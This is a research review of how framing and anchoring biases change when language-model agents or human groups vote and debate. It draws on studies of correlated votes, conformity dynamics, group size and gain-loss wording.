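The average size of a framing effect is not enough to predict how voting will change it. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and a model chooses the sure option 60% of the time under one frame and 40% under the other. If it has those same probabilities on every problem, a majority vote of eleven copies answering independently turns the 20-point effect into 51 points. But the same averages could come from a model that always gives the same answer to a given problem under a given frame. It might choose the sure option on 40 problems under both frames, choose the gamble on another 40, and switch from the sure option to the gamble on the remaining 20 when the frame changes. Eleven copies of this model would always agree, so the vote would leave the effect at 20 points.

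Real models lie between these cases, and the position can be measured. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, treat copies of a model as independent draws once the item is fixed. As the number of copies grows, the vote on each item settles on the model's most common answer to that item. The framing effect of a very large vote is therefore the share of items on which the most common answer switches from the sure option to the gamble between frames, minus the share on which it switches the other way. They also derive a limit on how much voting can change the average for a choice between two outcomes:

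|π̂ − p̄| ≤ 2 p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)

Here p̄ is the average probability over all items, and π̂ is the share of items on which that probability exceeds one half. The correlation ρ is the variance of the probability between items divided by p̄(1 − p̄). It is 0 if the model has the same probability on every item and 1 if it always gives the same answer to the same item. Fortuna and Bertalanič apply the limit to correct and incorrect answers, but the algebra is the same for sure options and gambles. If the averages are 60% and 40% and ρ is 0.9, voting can move each average by at most 4.8 points, so it can change the framing effect by at most about 10 points.

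Their experiments suggest that voting often changes little. They ran 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30, at a temperature of 0.4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one agent in a team of 30 was right on 54.4% of the problems. Plurality voting achieved almost none of that possible improvement, and the item-by-item calculation predicted the result of voting to within half a percentage point on average. Most of the models had to answer before giving their reasons, which lowered the scores. These questions had correct answers, however, and copies may vary more in a framing test with two evenly matched programmes.

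Mixing models from different companies does not guarantee independent votes either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) assembled nine judges from seven model families and had them label the logical relation between sentences. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what nine independent votes would have given, and it was hardly better than its best member, or worse. A standard formula for the worth of N correlated votes is

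N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is now the correlation between the errors of two judges. A correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce nine votes to the worth of two. An experimenter who puts nine into the formula for majority voting would then overstate what the vote does to a framing effect.

Averaging numbers behaves like the proportional scheme. If a frame raises every agent's estimate by 10%, it raises the average by 10%, and adding agents only reduces the random scatter around it. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of model copies make rough numerical estimates, such as orders of magnitude in physics and geography. Errors that the copies shared on an item made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging reduced the typical error by only about 6%.

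### Adding rounds of discussion

The matrix D covers a whole discussion in one step and does not describe how opinions change from round to round. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, fills this gap with an equation from the physics of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up and heat disturbs them. *Rational Group Decision Making* had applied a similar approach to human groups in 1997, and concluded that exchanges between people serve to align them, not to select an option. In Okawa's version, agents choose between two options over several rounds, and each sees what the others chose in the previous round:

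m(t + 1) = tanh[β(J m(t) + h)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- m(t) is the balance of opinion in round t. With the sure programme counted as +1 and the gamble as −1, it is the average of all the agents' choices, so the share choosing the sure programme is (1 + m)/2.
- J is the strength of conformity, the pull that the others' choices exert on an agent.
- h is the agent's own lean, positive if it favours the sure programme when nobody else's answer is in view.
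- β is the inverse of the noise in the agents' choices. Okawa sets it to 1/T, where T is the sampling temperature.
- tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Near zero it is almost a straight line with a slope of 1, and it flattens towards both ends.

The equation follows from the rule that each agent chooses the sure programme with probability 1 / (1 + exp{−2β[J m(t) + h]}). Averaging over a very large number of such agents gives the tanh expression.

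When the agents have no lean (h = 0), a small accidental majority fades if βJ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, because near an even split each round multiplies the imbalance m by roughly βJ. Suppose 60% of the agents happen to choose the sure programme, so that m = 0.2. If βJ is 0.5, m falls to 0.10 in the next round and 0.05 in the one after, and continues towards zero. If βJ is 2, m rises to 0.38, 0.64 and 0.86 over the next three rounds and settles at 0.96, which means about 98% of the agents choose the sure programme.

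Okawa models bias in general, such as a preference for American shares, and does not study framing. We can apply the equation to framing by treating the wording as a small shift in h, upward for "saved" and downward for "die". With J = 1, β = 2, h = ±0.05 and an even split at the start, a lone agent chooses the sure programme 55% of the time under "saved" and 45% under "die". The table shows how a very large group chooses over the course of the discussion.

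| | First answers | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure programme under "saved" | 55% | 65% | 80% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| Sure programme under "die" | 45% | 35% | 20% | 7% | 3% | 2% |

The balance of opinion settles at about +0.97 under one frame and −0.97 under the other. A 10-point framing effect in a single agent has become nearly unanimous support for opposite programmes under the two frames.

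Below the threshold, discussion still enlarges the effect when J is positive, but by less. For a small lean, the final imbalance is close to the lone agent's imbalance divided by 1 − βJ, so a 10-point effect grows to about 20 points if βJ is 0.5. When J is negative, agents tend to move away from what the others chose and the effect shrinks. If βJ is −0.5, 10 points fall to about 7. In this equation, the sign of J, rather than the threshold, determines whether discussion enlarges or shrinks the effect, as long as the lean is small and the group starts near an even split.

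A strong initial majority can nearly eliminate the framing effect. If βJ stays at 2 but 90% of the agents start in favour of the sure programme under both wordings, perhaps because they have read the same expert opinion, the group ends at 98% under "saved" and 97% under "die", a framing effect of about 1 point. In a very large group, a lean of this size cannot overturn a starting majority above about 55%. But a frame can overturn even a unanimous start once h exceeds 0.27 against the majority, which corresponds to a lone agent that prefers the other option about 75% of the time.

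With the same numbers, correcting for the wording after the first answers may be too late. Suppose an agent then points out that the two descriptions are equivalent, and this sets every agent's h to zero. With βJ at 0.5, the initial difference dies out within a few rounds. With βJ at 2, the group still goes to 98% or 2%, depending on the original wording, because the agents are now following one another. The transcript would include a correct analysis of the frame even though the frame had determined the decision.

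### Okawa's experiments

The experiments closest to a framing test used groups of eleven agents. In one task, the agents chose between the letters O and I, which had no relevant difference. In another, they chose whether Jane or John should do a task, in 33 scenarios written to reveal gender stereotypes. Okawa could adjust the lean directly by adding a constant to the model's raw score for one of the answers, which changes h the way a frame is supposed to. During the debates, agents shared only their choices and all revised them at the same time. The tests covered 11 models from five families, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3, Mistral and Qwen3.

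At low temperatures, even a weak lean made the group almost unanimous, but at higher temperatures it did not. The change was gradual, as the theory predicts for eleven agents, rather than the sharp jump it predicts for an infinite group. When Okawa fitted the equation to the debates at a temperature of 1.2, most of its predictions for the final balance fell within the measurement uncertainty.

Low temperature is an ambiguous test of conformity because β multiplies the agent's own lean as well as the pull of the others. With no conformity (J = 0), a lean of 0.05 and a temperature of 0.02, a lone agent already gives the same answer 99% of the time, and eleven such agents would be unanimous without any discussion. Growth in agreement between the first and last answers is better evidence. The fitted conformity values were positive for Llama and the basic version of Qwen and highest for DeepSeek,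 but negative for the GPT models on the Jane and John task. According to the equation, discussion among agents with negative values should weaken a small lean.

Two further experiments used more realistic tasks, with seven rounds and temperatures up to 1.5. In the first, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano advised a client on how to invest $10,000, and Okawa measured the share that went to American companies over 50 runs. In the second, six judges, all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4, compared the two models' answers to the same 148 questions. The bias here was a judge's preference for its own model's answers. At a temperature of 0.1, the slant in the first answers grew into a biased consensus within one or two rounds, while groups at 0.8 and 1.4 resisted it better. Performance, measured by investment returns and agreement with human judges, was also worse below 0.5. The returns covered only five weeks, so they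 are weak evidence of the quality of the advice.

Raising the temperature weakens conformity but makes each agent's choice more random, including choices that rest on good reasons. It is also not possible with models whose provider fixes the setting.

Okawa's other remedy is to mix different models in a group. At a temperature of 1.2, groups of three copies of the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek) reached final balances between −0.7 and 0.5 as the added lean varied. Groups with one copy of each stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Okawa had predicted the mixed results from the single-model groups alone by averaging the three models' tanh curves, so this is a fairly demanding test of the equation. Mixing should help less against a frame that pushes all three models in the same direction, since their leans then add up instead of partly cancelling.

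Mixing temperatures within a group had a much smaller effect. For investments, the measure of bias fell from 0.918 when all agents were at 1.5 to 0.898 when they were at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, with an error of about 0.010 on each figure. For the judges, it fell from 0.895 to 0.876, with an error of 0.038 on the first figure. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Where small groups depart from the theory

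The near-certain outcomes in the table of rounds hold for a very large group. With six agents, chance typically moves the balance of opinion in the first answers by about 0.4 in either direction, four times the 0.1 that the frame contributes. Suppose each member has a 55% chance of favoring an option under one frame and 45% under the other, and the group adopts whichever side is ahead after the first answers, with a coin toss for ties. The framing effect is then 19 points with six agents and 27 with eleven, compared with 97 points in the infinite group.

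All six agents in such a group may agree by the end of a run, yet two runs under the same wording would reach opposite decisions 48% of the time, compared with 52% for two runs under different wordings. Opposite decisions in a single pair of runs under different wordings are therefore almost no evidence of a framing effect.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies how outcomes change with the number of agents. The agents did not deliberate with each other. In each step, two agents drawn at random each picked one of two words, such as "her" or "his", and gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers recorded the probability that a model would pick each word after every possible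 history, then sampled choices from these probabilities. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words.

Larger populations settled more reliably on the same word. In one case with GPT-4o, the share of runs that ended on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the population grew. The size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", while chance still affected the outcome for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White" at around 10,000 agents. The number of agents needed for the large-group predictions to apply therefore differs from case to case, and a panel of six may or may not be large enough.

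Some of the results do not fit an equation with a fixed lean and a positive J. In populations of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a lone agent's preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where the lone agent had none. A lone Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", lone agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 converged on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

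The way a model responds to what others have said can explain this. If an agent yields more readily to a majority for one word than to an equal majority for the other, the group drifts towards the first word whatever its members preferred at the start. This is a weaker form of the asymmetry in the "truth wins" scheme, and it doesn't show up in a lone agent's probabilities. A frame could affect a debating panel in the same way, by making agents yield more readily to supporters of the sure programme under "saved" than under "die". But the game rewards matching for its own sake, so agents probably yield more readily in it than they would if their task were to find the better programme.

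The number of other agents may also matter less than the theory implies. In Okawa's version for finite groups, the social pull on an agent grows with the number of answers it sees, and showing each agent fewer answers did weaken the consensus in the experiments. But when Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents revise their answers on the school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 26.5 percentage points when an agent saw one peer and by 26.6 when it saw 29. Much of the gain probably came from having a second chance to think, since a single agent with five times the text allowance also improved by 12.4 points. A framing effect might likewise change between the first and last rounds because the agents reconsidered, not because they saw one another's answers. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would need a control group of agents that revise their answers over the same number of rounds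 without seeing anyone else's.

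## Framing and anchoring in human groups

Early experiments on framing in human groups contradicted one another. In 1986, Neale and colleagues gave people several scenarios, including a version of the epidemic problem. Each person answered alone and then reconsidered the same scenarios, in the same wording, with a group. The framing effect was smaller in the groups, and the researchers suggested that groups focus on what is relevant to a decision and disregard details such as wording. A year later, McGuire and colleagues reported a larger framing effect in groups of three than in individuals.

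Research on other biases was no clearer. When Kerr and colleagues reviewed it in 1996, they found fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals with groups. These covered 15 biases, seven of which appeared in only one study each. Discussion strengthened a bias somewhat more often than it weakened it, but neither result predominated.

Kerr and colleagues also warned that small samples can make groups look less biased than they are. Thirty people working alone give thirty answers, but in groups of three they give only ten. An effect of the same size can therefore be statistically significant among individuals but not among groups, and researchers can easily conclude, mistakenly, that discussion removed it.

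### Opinions formed before the meeting

The participants in the 1986 experiment had all chosen an answer before their groups met. Experimenters often ask for this so that they know where each member started. But someone who has already written down a choice may want to defend it, so these groups may behave differently from groups that meet a problem together for the first time. Language models in a simultaneous debate also choose an answer before any discussion, so the same may apply to them.

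Milch and colleagues tested whether this preparation matters. They recruited 102 people, mostly in their twenties, from student clubs and workplaces, in 34 groups of three who already knew one another. Each member first answered one of two problems alone. The group then discussed both problems and had to reach a consensus on each, so it had prepared for only one of them. The wording of each problem stayed the same throughout.

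One problem adapted the epidemic scenario so that West Nile virus was about to infect 600 students. Participants chose between a gamble with a one-in-three chance of protecting everyone and a research programme with a certain outcome, described in one frame as protecting 200 students and in the other as leaving 400 infected. The table shows how many chose the gamble.

| | "Protected" wording | "Infected" wording | Framing effect |
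|---|---|---|---|
| 54 individuals | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 18 prepared groups | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 16 new groups | 60% | 83% | 23 points |

The framing effect across all 34 groups was 26 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect for individuals was significant, but the difference between the two effects was not. With so few groups, the 95% confidence interval for the group effect runs from about −4 to 56 points. If members with these leanings had taken a majority vote without discussion, the effect would have been about 40 points, which is well inside that interval. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that discussion protects people from framing, but the results are compatible with discussion substantially weakening or strengthening the effect.

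Milch and colleagues call the effect medium-sized for individuals and small for groups, based on coefficients of 0.40 and 0.27. But the percentages they report give a coefficient of about 0.32 for individuals, so the two effects were closer than these labels suggest.

The other problem was about a cash prize for the group, which two randomly chosen groups would really receive. In the "delay" version, a group could take $65 that day or wait three months for a larger sum. In the "accelerate" version, it could have $75 in three months or take a smaller sum that day. The researchers offered a series of amounts to find the point at which a group switched, and from this they calculated a discount factor:

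d = (x₁ / x₂)^(1 / (t₂ − t₁))

Here x₁ is the sum today that the group values as much as x₂ later, and t₂ − t₁ is the wait in years. The result, d, is the present value of a dollar received in a year, so a higher d means more patience. If a group values $65 today and $75 in three months equally, d is (65/75)⁴, or 0.56.

People are usually less patient when asked about delaying a reward than when asked about bringing one forward. The individuals leaned this way, with average discount factors of 0.54 for delay and 0.64 for acceleration, though the difference was not significant. The prepared groups did too, at 0.67 and 0.79. The new groups showed the opposite pattern, with 0.94 for delay and 0.57 for acceleration. At a factor of 0.94, about $66 in three months would compensate for giving up $65 today, whereas at 0.54 it would take about $76.

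The new groups that considered a delay also talked the longest, about 7 minutes on average, against 2.6 to 3.5 minutes in the other conditions, and they most often mentioned the needs of their group or organisation. Milch and colleagues could not establish that such reasons caused the patience. The reversal also rests on only 15 groups, and the researchers acknowledge that the two versions did not strictly describe the same choice. The result is better evidence that preparation changes how a group responds to a question than that discussion reverses framing effects in general.

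Preparation made no detectable difference in the virus problem, although Milch and colleagues had expected it to strengthen framing effects. They cite a 2003 experiment by Moon and colleagues, in which groups whose members had already made up their minds were less willing than individuals to abandon failing projects. Preparation alone also cannot explain why earlier studies disagree, because the groups in the 1986 experiment had prepared and still showed a smaller framing effect.

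### Same frames and mixed frames

A group may also depend less on one wording if its members have seen another. In *Framing Effects and Choice Shifts in Group Decision Making* (Paese, Bieser and Tubbs, 1993), people answered alone and then in groups that were given either the same frame or the opposite one. According to Milch and colleagues' summary of the results for the epidemic problem, groups given the same frame showed a larger framing effect than individuals, at least when the frame was about gains, while groups given the opposite frame showed a smaller one.

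The experiment's results differed across its four scenarios, and Kerr and colleagues count it in their review as showing amplification in one place and no effect in another. The groups that kept their frame also had almost the same task as those in the 1986 experiment, where the effect shrank, so something other than the match between frames must explain why the two studies disagree.

Yaniv's *Group diversity and decision quality* (2011) compared groups whose members had all read the same frame with groups whose members had read different ones. Participants first read a choice between a risky and a risk-free option, framed from one of two perspectives, and each stated a preference. They then considered the same problem, or a related one, in a group. The framing effect was larger in the same-frame groups than in individual preferences, and it fell to zero in the mixed groups.

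Yaniv relates the growth to group polarisation, the tendency of people who lean one way to lean further that way after talking to one another. One explanation, which Vinokur and Burnstein tested in the 1970s, is that like-minded people give one another new arguments for the view they share. People who favour caution, for example, mostly think of arguments for caution, so when they meet, each hears several new reasons for it and few against it. In a mixed group, half of what a member hears may come from people whose frame suggested the opposite choice.

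The fall to zero may be partly due to the design. If a mixed group returns one decision, its members share it whichever frame they read, even if each is still as sensitive to wording as before. An experimenter would need to test them again, alone, on a new problem to find out whether discussion had made them less sensitive to wording.

When a framing effect grows in same-frame groups, the cause is also ambiguous, because a majority vote can enlarge a small leaning without any discussion. *When two heads are better than one* separates the effect of discussion from the effect of combining answers, using pairs of people who answered perceptual and general-knowledge questions. The researchers calculated how each pair would perform if the more confident member's answer always won. Earlier work had found that this rule does better than the pair's better member on questions most people get right,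 and worse than the worse member on questions most people get wrong. Real discussion changed performance in the same direction as the rule, but by more. Discussion therefore added to the amplification from combining answers, probably because the partners exchanged arguments. None of the questions tested framing, but combining answers and discussing them could both enlarge a framing effect in a same-frame group.

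But discussion does not always amplify such tendencies. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large group experiments on biases that could make a foreign policy more aggressive. Researchers have since repeated the design with language models. The first bias was the willingness to take risks to avoid losses, which also appears in the epidemic problem. The second was reactive devaluation, or thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. The third was the intentionality bias, a readiness to see other people's actions as deliberate.

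Groups were as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Whether members decided as equals or within a hierarchy made no significant difference. The experiments were large, so having too few groups is a less likely explanation for finding no reduction in bias than it is in Milch and colleagues' study. The result counts against the idea that individual biases disappear when officials decide in groups.

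Diverse groups did no better in these experiments and were slightly more prone to dissension. This need not conflict with Yaniv's result, because if every member has read about losses, differences in background do not guarantee that anyone will bring up the gains. By contrast, *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) reports that small groups overcame intuitive biases through dialogue, and that groups with greater cognitive diversity (more varied ways of thinking) were more successful. Diversity probably helps when it raises the chance that one member will notice what the others have missed.

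### Whether members can prove that the frames are equivalent

Milch and colleagues thought groups should do well on the virus problem because any member can prove that the two descriptions match. They expected groups to restate the problem in the other frame's terms more than individuals do, and so to be less affected by its wording.

Participants' written reasons give some support to the first expectation. Working alone, people gave an average of 1.13 reasons about helping or saving under the "protected" wording and 0.57 under the "infected" wording. The difference almost vanished after the same people discussed the problem in groups, which gave 0.63 and 0.60. But among all groups, reasons that mentioned illness or death were still more common under the "infected" wording, at 0.56 compared with 0.11. Although the prepared groups described the problem more broadly, they still chose the gamble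 30 percentage points more often under that wording.

How a group felt about certainty predicted its decision better than the frame did. Of the 22 groups that gave no reason involving certainty, 20 chose the gamble, compared with 3 of the 12 that gave at least one. People may write down reasons to justify a decision they have already made, but the recorded discussions also showed that groups were less likely to gamble the more often their members spoke in favour of the certain option.

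This helps explain why an easy proof may change so little. The proof does not settle how much certainty is worth, and the wording may already have influenced how the group judges this.

Someone also has to think of comparing the two descriptions. In a same-frame group, nobody has read the other description, and nothing in the problem hints that one exists. Members of a mixed group learn that there are two as soon as they discuss what they read. This could have contributed to Yaniv's result, along with opposite leanings cancelling out.

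### How one-sided the case is

Experiments on juries suggest another reason why framing studies disagree. In 1978, Kaplan and Miller found that irrelevant information influenced juries less than it influenced individual jurors. According to Kerr and colleagues' voting calculation, juries should be influenced less than individuals only when the evidence clearly favors one side, and more when the evidence is balanced.

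Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999) tested this prediction in *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries*. Their irrelevant information was prejudicial pretrial publicity, which jurors should ignore. The researchers used two versions of the same legal case, one with a moderate conviction rate and one with an extreme rate. As predicted, publicity influenced juries more than individual jurors in the moderate version and less in the extreme version.

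This is stronger evidence than an explanation devised after conflicting results, because the theory predicted where the direction would change. Publicity adds information to a case instead of redescribing it, so it is not strictly a frame. But if a small influence sways a group more when opinion is divided, that should hold whether the influence comes from a newspaper or from the wording of a question.

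Framing experiments have used many scenarios, and people's initial preferences are more evenly split in some than in others. Milch and colleagues' participants were evenly divided under one wording, whereas a clear majority of Tversky and Kahneman's favored one option under each wording. Discussion could therefore enlarge the framing effect in one scenario and shrink it in another, even if groups reached their decisions in the same way in both.

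### Anchors

Human groups are also vulnerable to anchors. *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment* (Whyte and Sebenius, 1997) compared groups with individuals, and Milch and colleagues cite it as evidence that groups are at least as prone to anchoring as people working alone.

Discussion may weaken the effect of an anchor without eliminating it. In *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts*, people given a high or low anchor decided alone, then in a group, then alone again. Anchors affected groups in much the same way as individuals, but after discussion, people's choices were further from the anchor than their first answers had been. Some of this shift could come from considering the question a second time.

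*Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions* tested individuals and groups of three on a standard problem from business research, in which a seller has to decide how much stock to order before knowing the demand. Participants received several pieces of information that could each serve as an anchor. Groups were less prone to error than individuals, but the two did not differ in their tendency to anchor. An experimenter who measured only accuracy might therefore wrongly conclude that discussion had reduced anchoring.

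de Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018), in *The anchoring-bias in groups*, investigated how an anchor gets into a group's decision. It might distort members' opinions before they talk, or it might distort the discussion by leading them to share mainly the information that fits it. Across three studies, they found evidence that anchors affect individual preferences quickly and early, but none that they bias the exchange of information. A perfectly open discussion could therefore still end near the anchor, because everyone arrived with an estimate that was already too close to it.

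In the same experiments, process accountability and competition between members both reduced anchoring, while cooperative groups were susceptible. Under process accountability, members expect to have to justify how they reached their decision, whatever its outcome. Competitive members may have more reason to question a number that everyone else accepts, although competition could also discourage them from sharing what they know.

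Giving group members different anchors, as Yaniv did with frames, might make their errors cancel. *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors* tested individuals who each saw both a low and a high anchor. Their estimates fell between those of people who saw only the low anchor and those of people who saw only the high one, but the first anchor they saw had a disproportionate influence. Opposite anchors might therefore cancel if each member considers one privately and the group averages the estimates, but not if everyone hears the same one first.

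## Gain-loss and other wording changes in language-model groups

Most evidence on framing effects in language models comes from models answering alone. Far fewer experiments have given groups two wordings of the same problem to discuss, and those groups consisted mostly of older conversational models, whose answers depend strongly on wording. The single-model results show how much framing affects members before they discuss a problem, and how hard it is to write two equivalent wordings.

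### How far wording sways a single model

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (March 2026), Wang and Zhang gave 82 models from 11 families a voting game about survival. Each player picks A or B. Those who pick A always live, and those who pick B live only if enough others also pick B. The "individual" wording states that A means survival and that B means death if fewer than half choose it. The "collective" wording states that B-choosers die if most people choose A, and that everyone survives if most choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times at a temperature of 0.1. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials under the individual wording and 68.8% under the collective one, a framing effect of 64.5 percentage points.

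The two prompts are equivalent only if the reader fills in some gaps. The individual wording implies that B-choosers live if there is an exact tie, whereas the collective wording doesn't specify what happens, but a tie among all living humans is too unlikely to matter much. More importantly, only the individual wording states that A is always safe, and only the collective wording states that everyone survives if B wins. A careful reader can infer both facts from either prompt, but Kühberger's experiment on the epidemic problem showed that people's framing effects depend on such omissions. The individual wording also opens with a sentence stating that every living human must choose, which the collective wording lacks. The 64.5 points therefore reflect both a change of emphasis and a change in what the prompt makes explicit.

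Players in this game could also have a good reason to respond to the wording. A player who wants everybody to live should choose B only if many others are likely to do so. If all players read the same prompt, and the collective wording makes cooperation seem more natural, B is a better choice under that wording. This reason doesn't apply to the epidemic problem, where the outcome does not depend on anyone else's choice.

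The effect varied widely between model families. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models rose only from 25% to 35%. Among the Claude models, every valid answer was A under the individual wording and B under the collective one. Refusals and other invalid answers made up 6% and 10% of all trials, and excluding them raises the overall effect to 72 points.

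Wang and Zhang hypothesised that isolation amplifies framing effects, because agents that cannot talk to one another depend more on the prompt. They did not test this, since they ran no groups that held discussions. Their data do imply that majority voting would increase the framing effect even without discussion, from 64.5 to about 91 percentage points. If eleven answers were drawn at random from the pool for each wording, a majority would choose B about 91% of the time under the collective wording and almost never under the individual one.

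Practical advice changes less dramatically. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about whether to take a risky step involving health, money, careers or legal rights. The prompt gave either the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, or the chance of not getting it, 40%. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. Their answers differed between the two frames in 32.41% of 6,644 cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%.

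Almost all the changes were moves into or out of "uncertain". In 1,301 cases a model went from uncertain under the gain wording to no under the loss wording, and in 681 it went from yes to uncertain. These two moves account for 92% of the changes, so the loss wording consistently made the advice more negative. Variation between repeated runs explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeated answers to the same prompt disagreed 7% of the time, compared with 34% for answers to differently framed prompts.

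When some members are uncertain under one wording, a group can reverse its answer even though no member switches between yes and no. Suppose a panel of six counts only yes and no votes. Under the gain wording, two members say yes and four are uncertain, so the panel says yes. Under the loss wording, three of the uncertain members say no, so the panel says no by three votes to two.

The wording also affected the models' explanations. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which frame had produced them. They rated answers to loss wordings as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and directing the user more firmly (3.55 against 3.23). Other agents would read these explanations in a discussion, so an agent could pass on some of the frame's influence even when its vote stays the same.

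Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, may be less susceptible to gain-loss wording. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 responded little to this wording, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 responded considerably more than people did. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

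It is less clear that this result concerns equivalent descriptions. Ge and colleagues measured consistency between frames as

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is the share of runs in which a model picks a given option. The score is highest when a model picks opposite options in the two versions. That would be the right response if the loss version turned every possible gain into a loss of the same size, but then the two versions would describe different outcomes.

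Results from the other studies suggest that reasoning reduces framing effects without removing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues count as a reasoning model, changed its advice in 32.56% of Zhang and colleagues' cases, and GPT-5 did so in 33.40%. In the voting game, the framing effect was 25 points for models with their thinking mode on and 76 points for the rest. The two groups contained different models, so thinking may not explain the whole difference.

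### What more text does to a framing effect

A discussion adds text to an agent's prompt, some of which may describe the problem in the other frame. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested something similar without peers. They used four scenarios, a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each with a gain and a loss wording. The safe option kept 200 of 600 units for certain, and the risky option kept all or none. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards about the options, or none at all. The table gives the framing effect as the drop in safe choices, in percentage points, from gain to loss wording.

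| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Two cards reduced the effect in every model, but four cards made it larger than it was originally for GPT-4o-mini. The reductions are hard to interpret. One card described outcomes as kept and another described them as lost, so reading both may have made the frame less important. But most of the added details counted against the gamble, so they gave a model that leaned towards the gamble under the loss wording reasons to choose the safe option, even if it was still as sensitive to wording. One-sided arguments in a discussion could have the same effect. The prompt also changed from one step to two when cards were available.

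Zhang and colleagues more directly isolated the effect of showing both frames. When the prompt stated the chance of success and the chance of failure together, the flip rate fell from 34.20% to 6.68%, about the level of variation between repeated runs. Telling the models to work out the complementary probability and base their advice on it reduced the rate only to 22.83%. In a discussion, one agent could supply the missing number, but it would have to do so before the others settled on an answer.

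Chandramouli and Gernand also gave their scenarios to 198 students. In decisions made after opening at most one card, the students chose the safe option 19 points more often under gain wording than loss wording. They always saw two gain scenarios first, then two loss scenarios on different topics. The difference may therefore partly reflect topic and order, and can't be fairly compared with the models' 27 to 79 points.

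A framing effect may also fade over a long task without any discussion. *A Push Down the Mountain* (November 2026) followed a single trading agent in a simulated market. It reports that the agent made the trade a counterparty wanted in 15 of 60 cases under loss framing and 6 of 60 under gain framing. The effect of the loss framing shrank by about 6 points with each later request. An experimenter who saw a similar decline over several rounds of debate could easily attribute it to the other agents.

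### Moral statements turned round

Erisken and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that put two wordings to both single models and groups. In June 2025, they used 90 statements from the Greatest Good Benchmark, a test of utilitarian attitudes. Forty concern instrumental harm, or hurting some people for the greater benefit of others, and fifty concern impartial beneficence, or giving everyone's welfare equal weight even at a cost to oneself. A model rates each statement from 1 to 7, with higher ratings indicating a more utilitarian view.

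The researchers then applied what they call double inversion, which reverses both the statement and the answer scale. One original statement is that it is right to cause people extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions. The inverted statement is that it is right to let the millions go on suffering rather than cause that pain. The original scale runs from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and the inverted scale swaps these labels. A model that opposes the experiment should disagree with the original statement and agree with the inverted one, giving a low number both times.

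But these statements are not strict opposites. Someone who thinks that neither causing the pain nor letting millions suffer is morally correct would disagree with both. They would answer 2 on the original scale and 6 on the inverted one, and would appear to have changed their mind by four points. Another item has the same problem. One version states a duty to share food equally with a stranger, the other a duty to put one's own supply first, and a person who considers sharing optional would reject both.

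Inversion also changes which harm the reader meets first. The original painkiller statement begins with the pain of the experiment, and the inverted one begins with the suffering of millions. Erisken and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harm may lead them to react most strongly to the first harm mentioned. If so, part of the difference is an order effect. Separating the effect of order from that of wording would require versions of each statement that swap the clauses but keep the wording.

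When models answered alone, inverting the statements shifted most models' scores for instrumental harm considerably, sometimes across the neutral midpoint of 4. Scores for impartial beneficence shifted less, and in both directions. Llama 3.1 8B's scores instead stayed nearly constant for harm and shifted greatly for beneficence. The models' stated reasons suggested that they had understood the inverted statements.

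The group score was the average of six agents' answers in the fourth round. Unlike a majority vote, an average does not itself enlarge a difference between wordings, so a change from single model to group must come from the discussion. First speakers' answers support this, because they were statistically indistinguishable from isolated models' answers.

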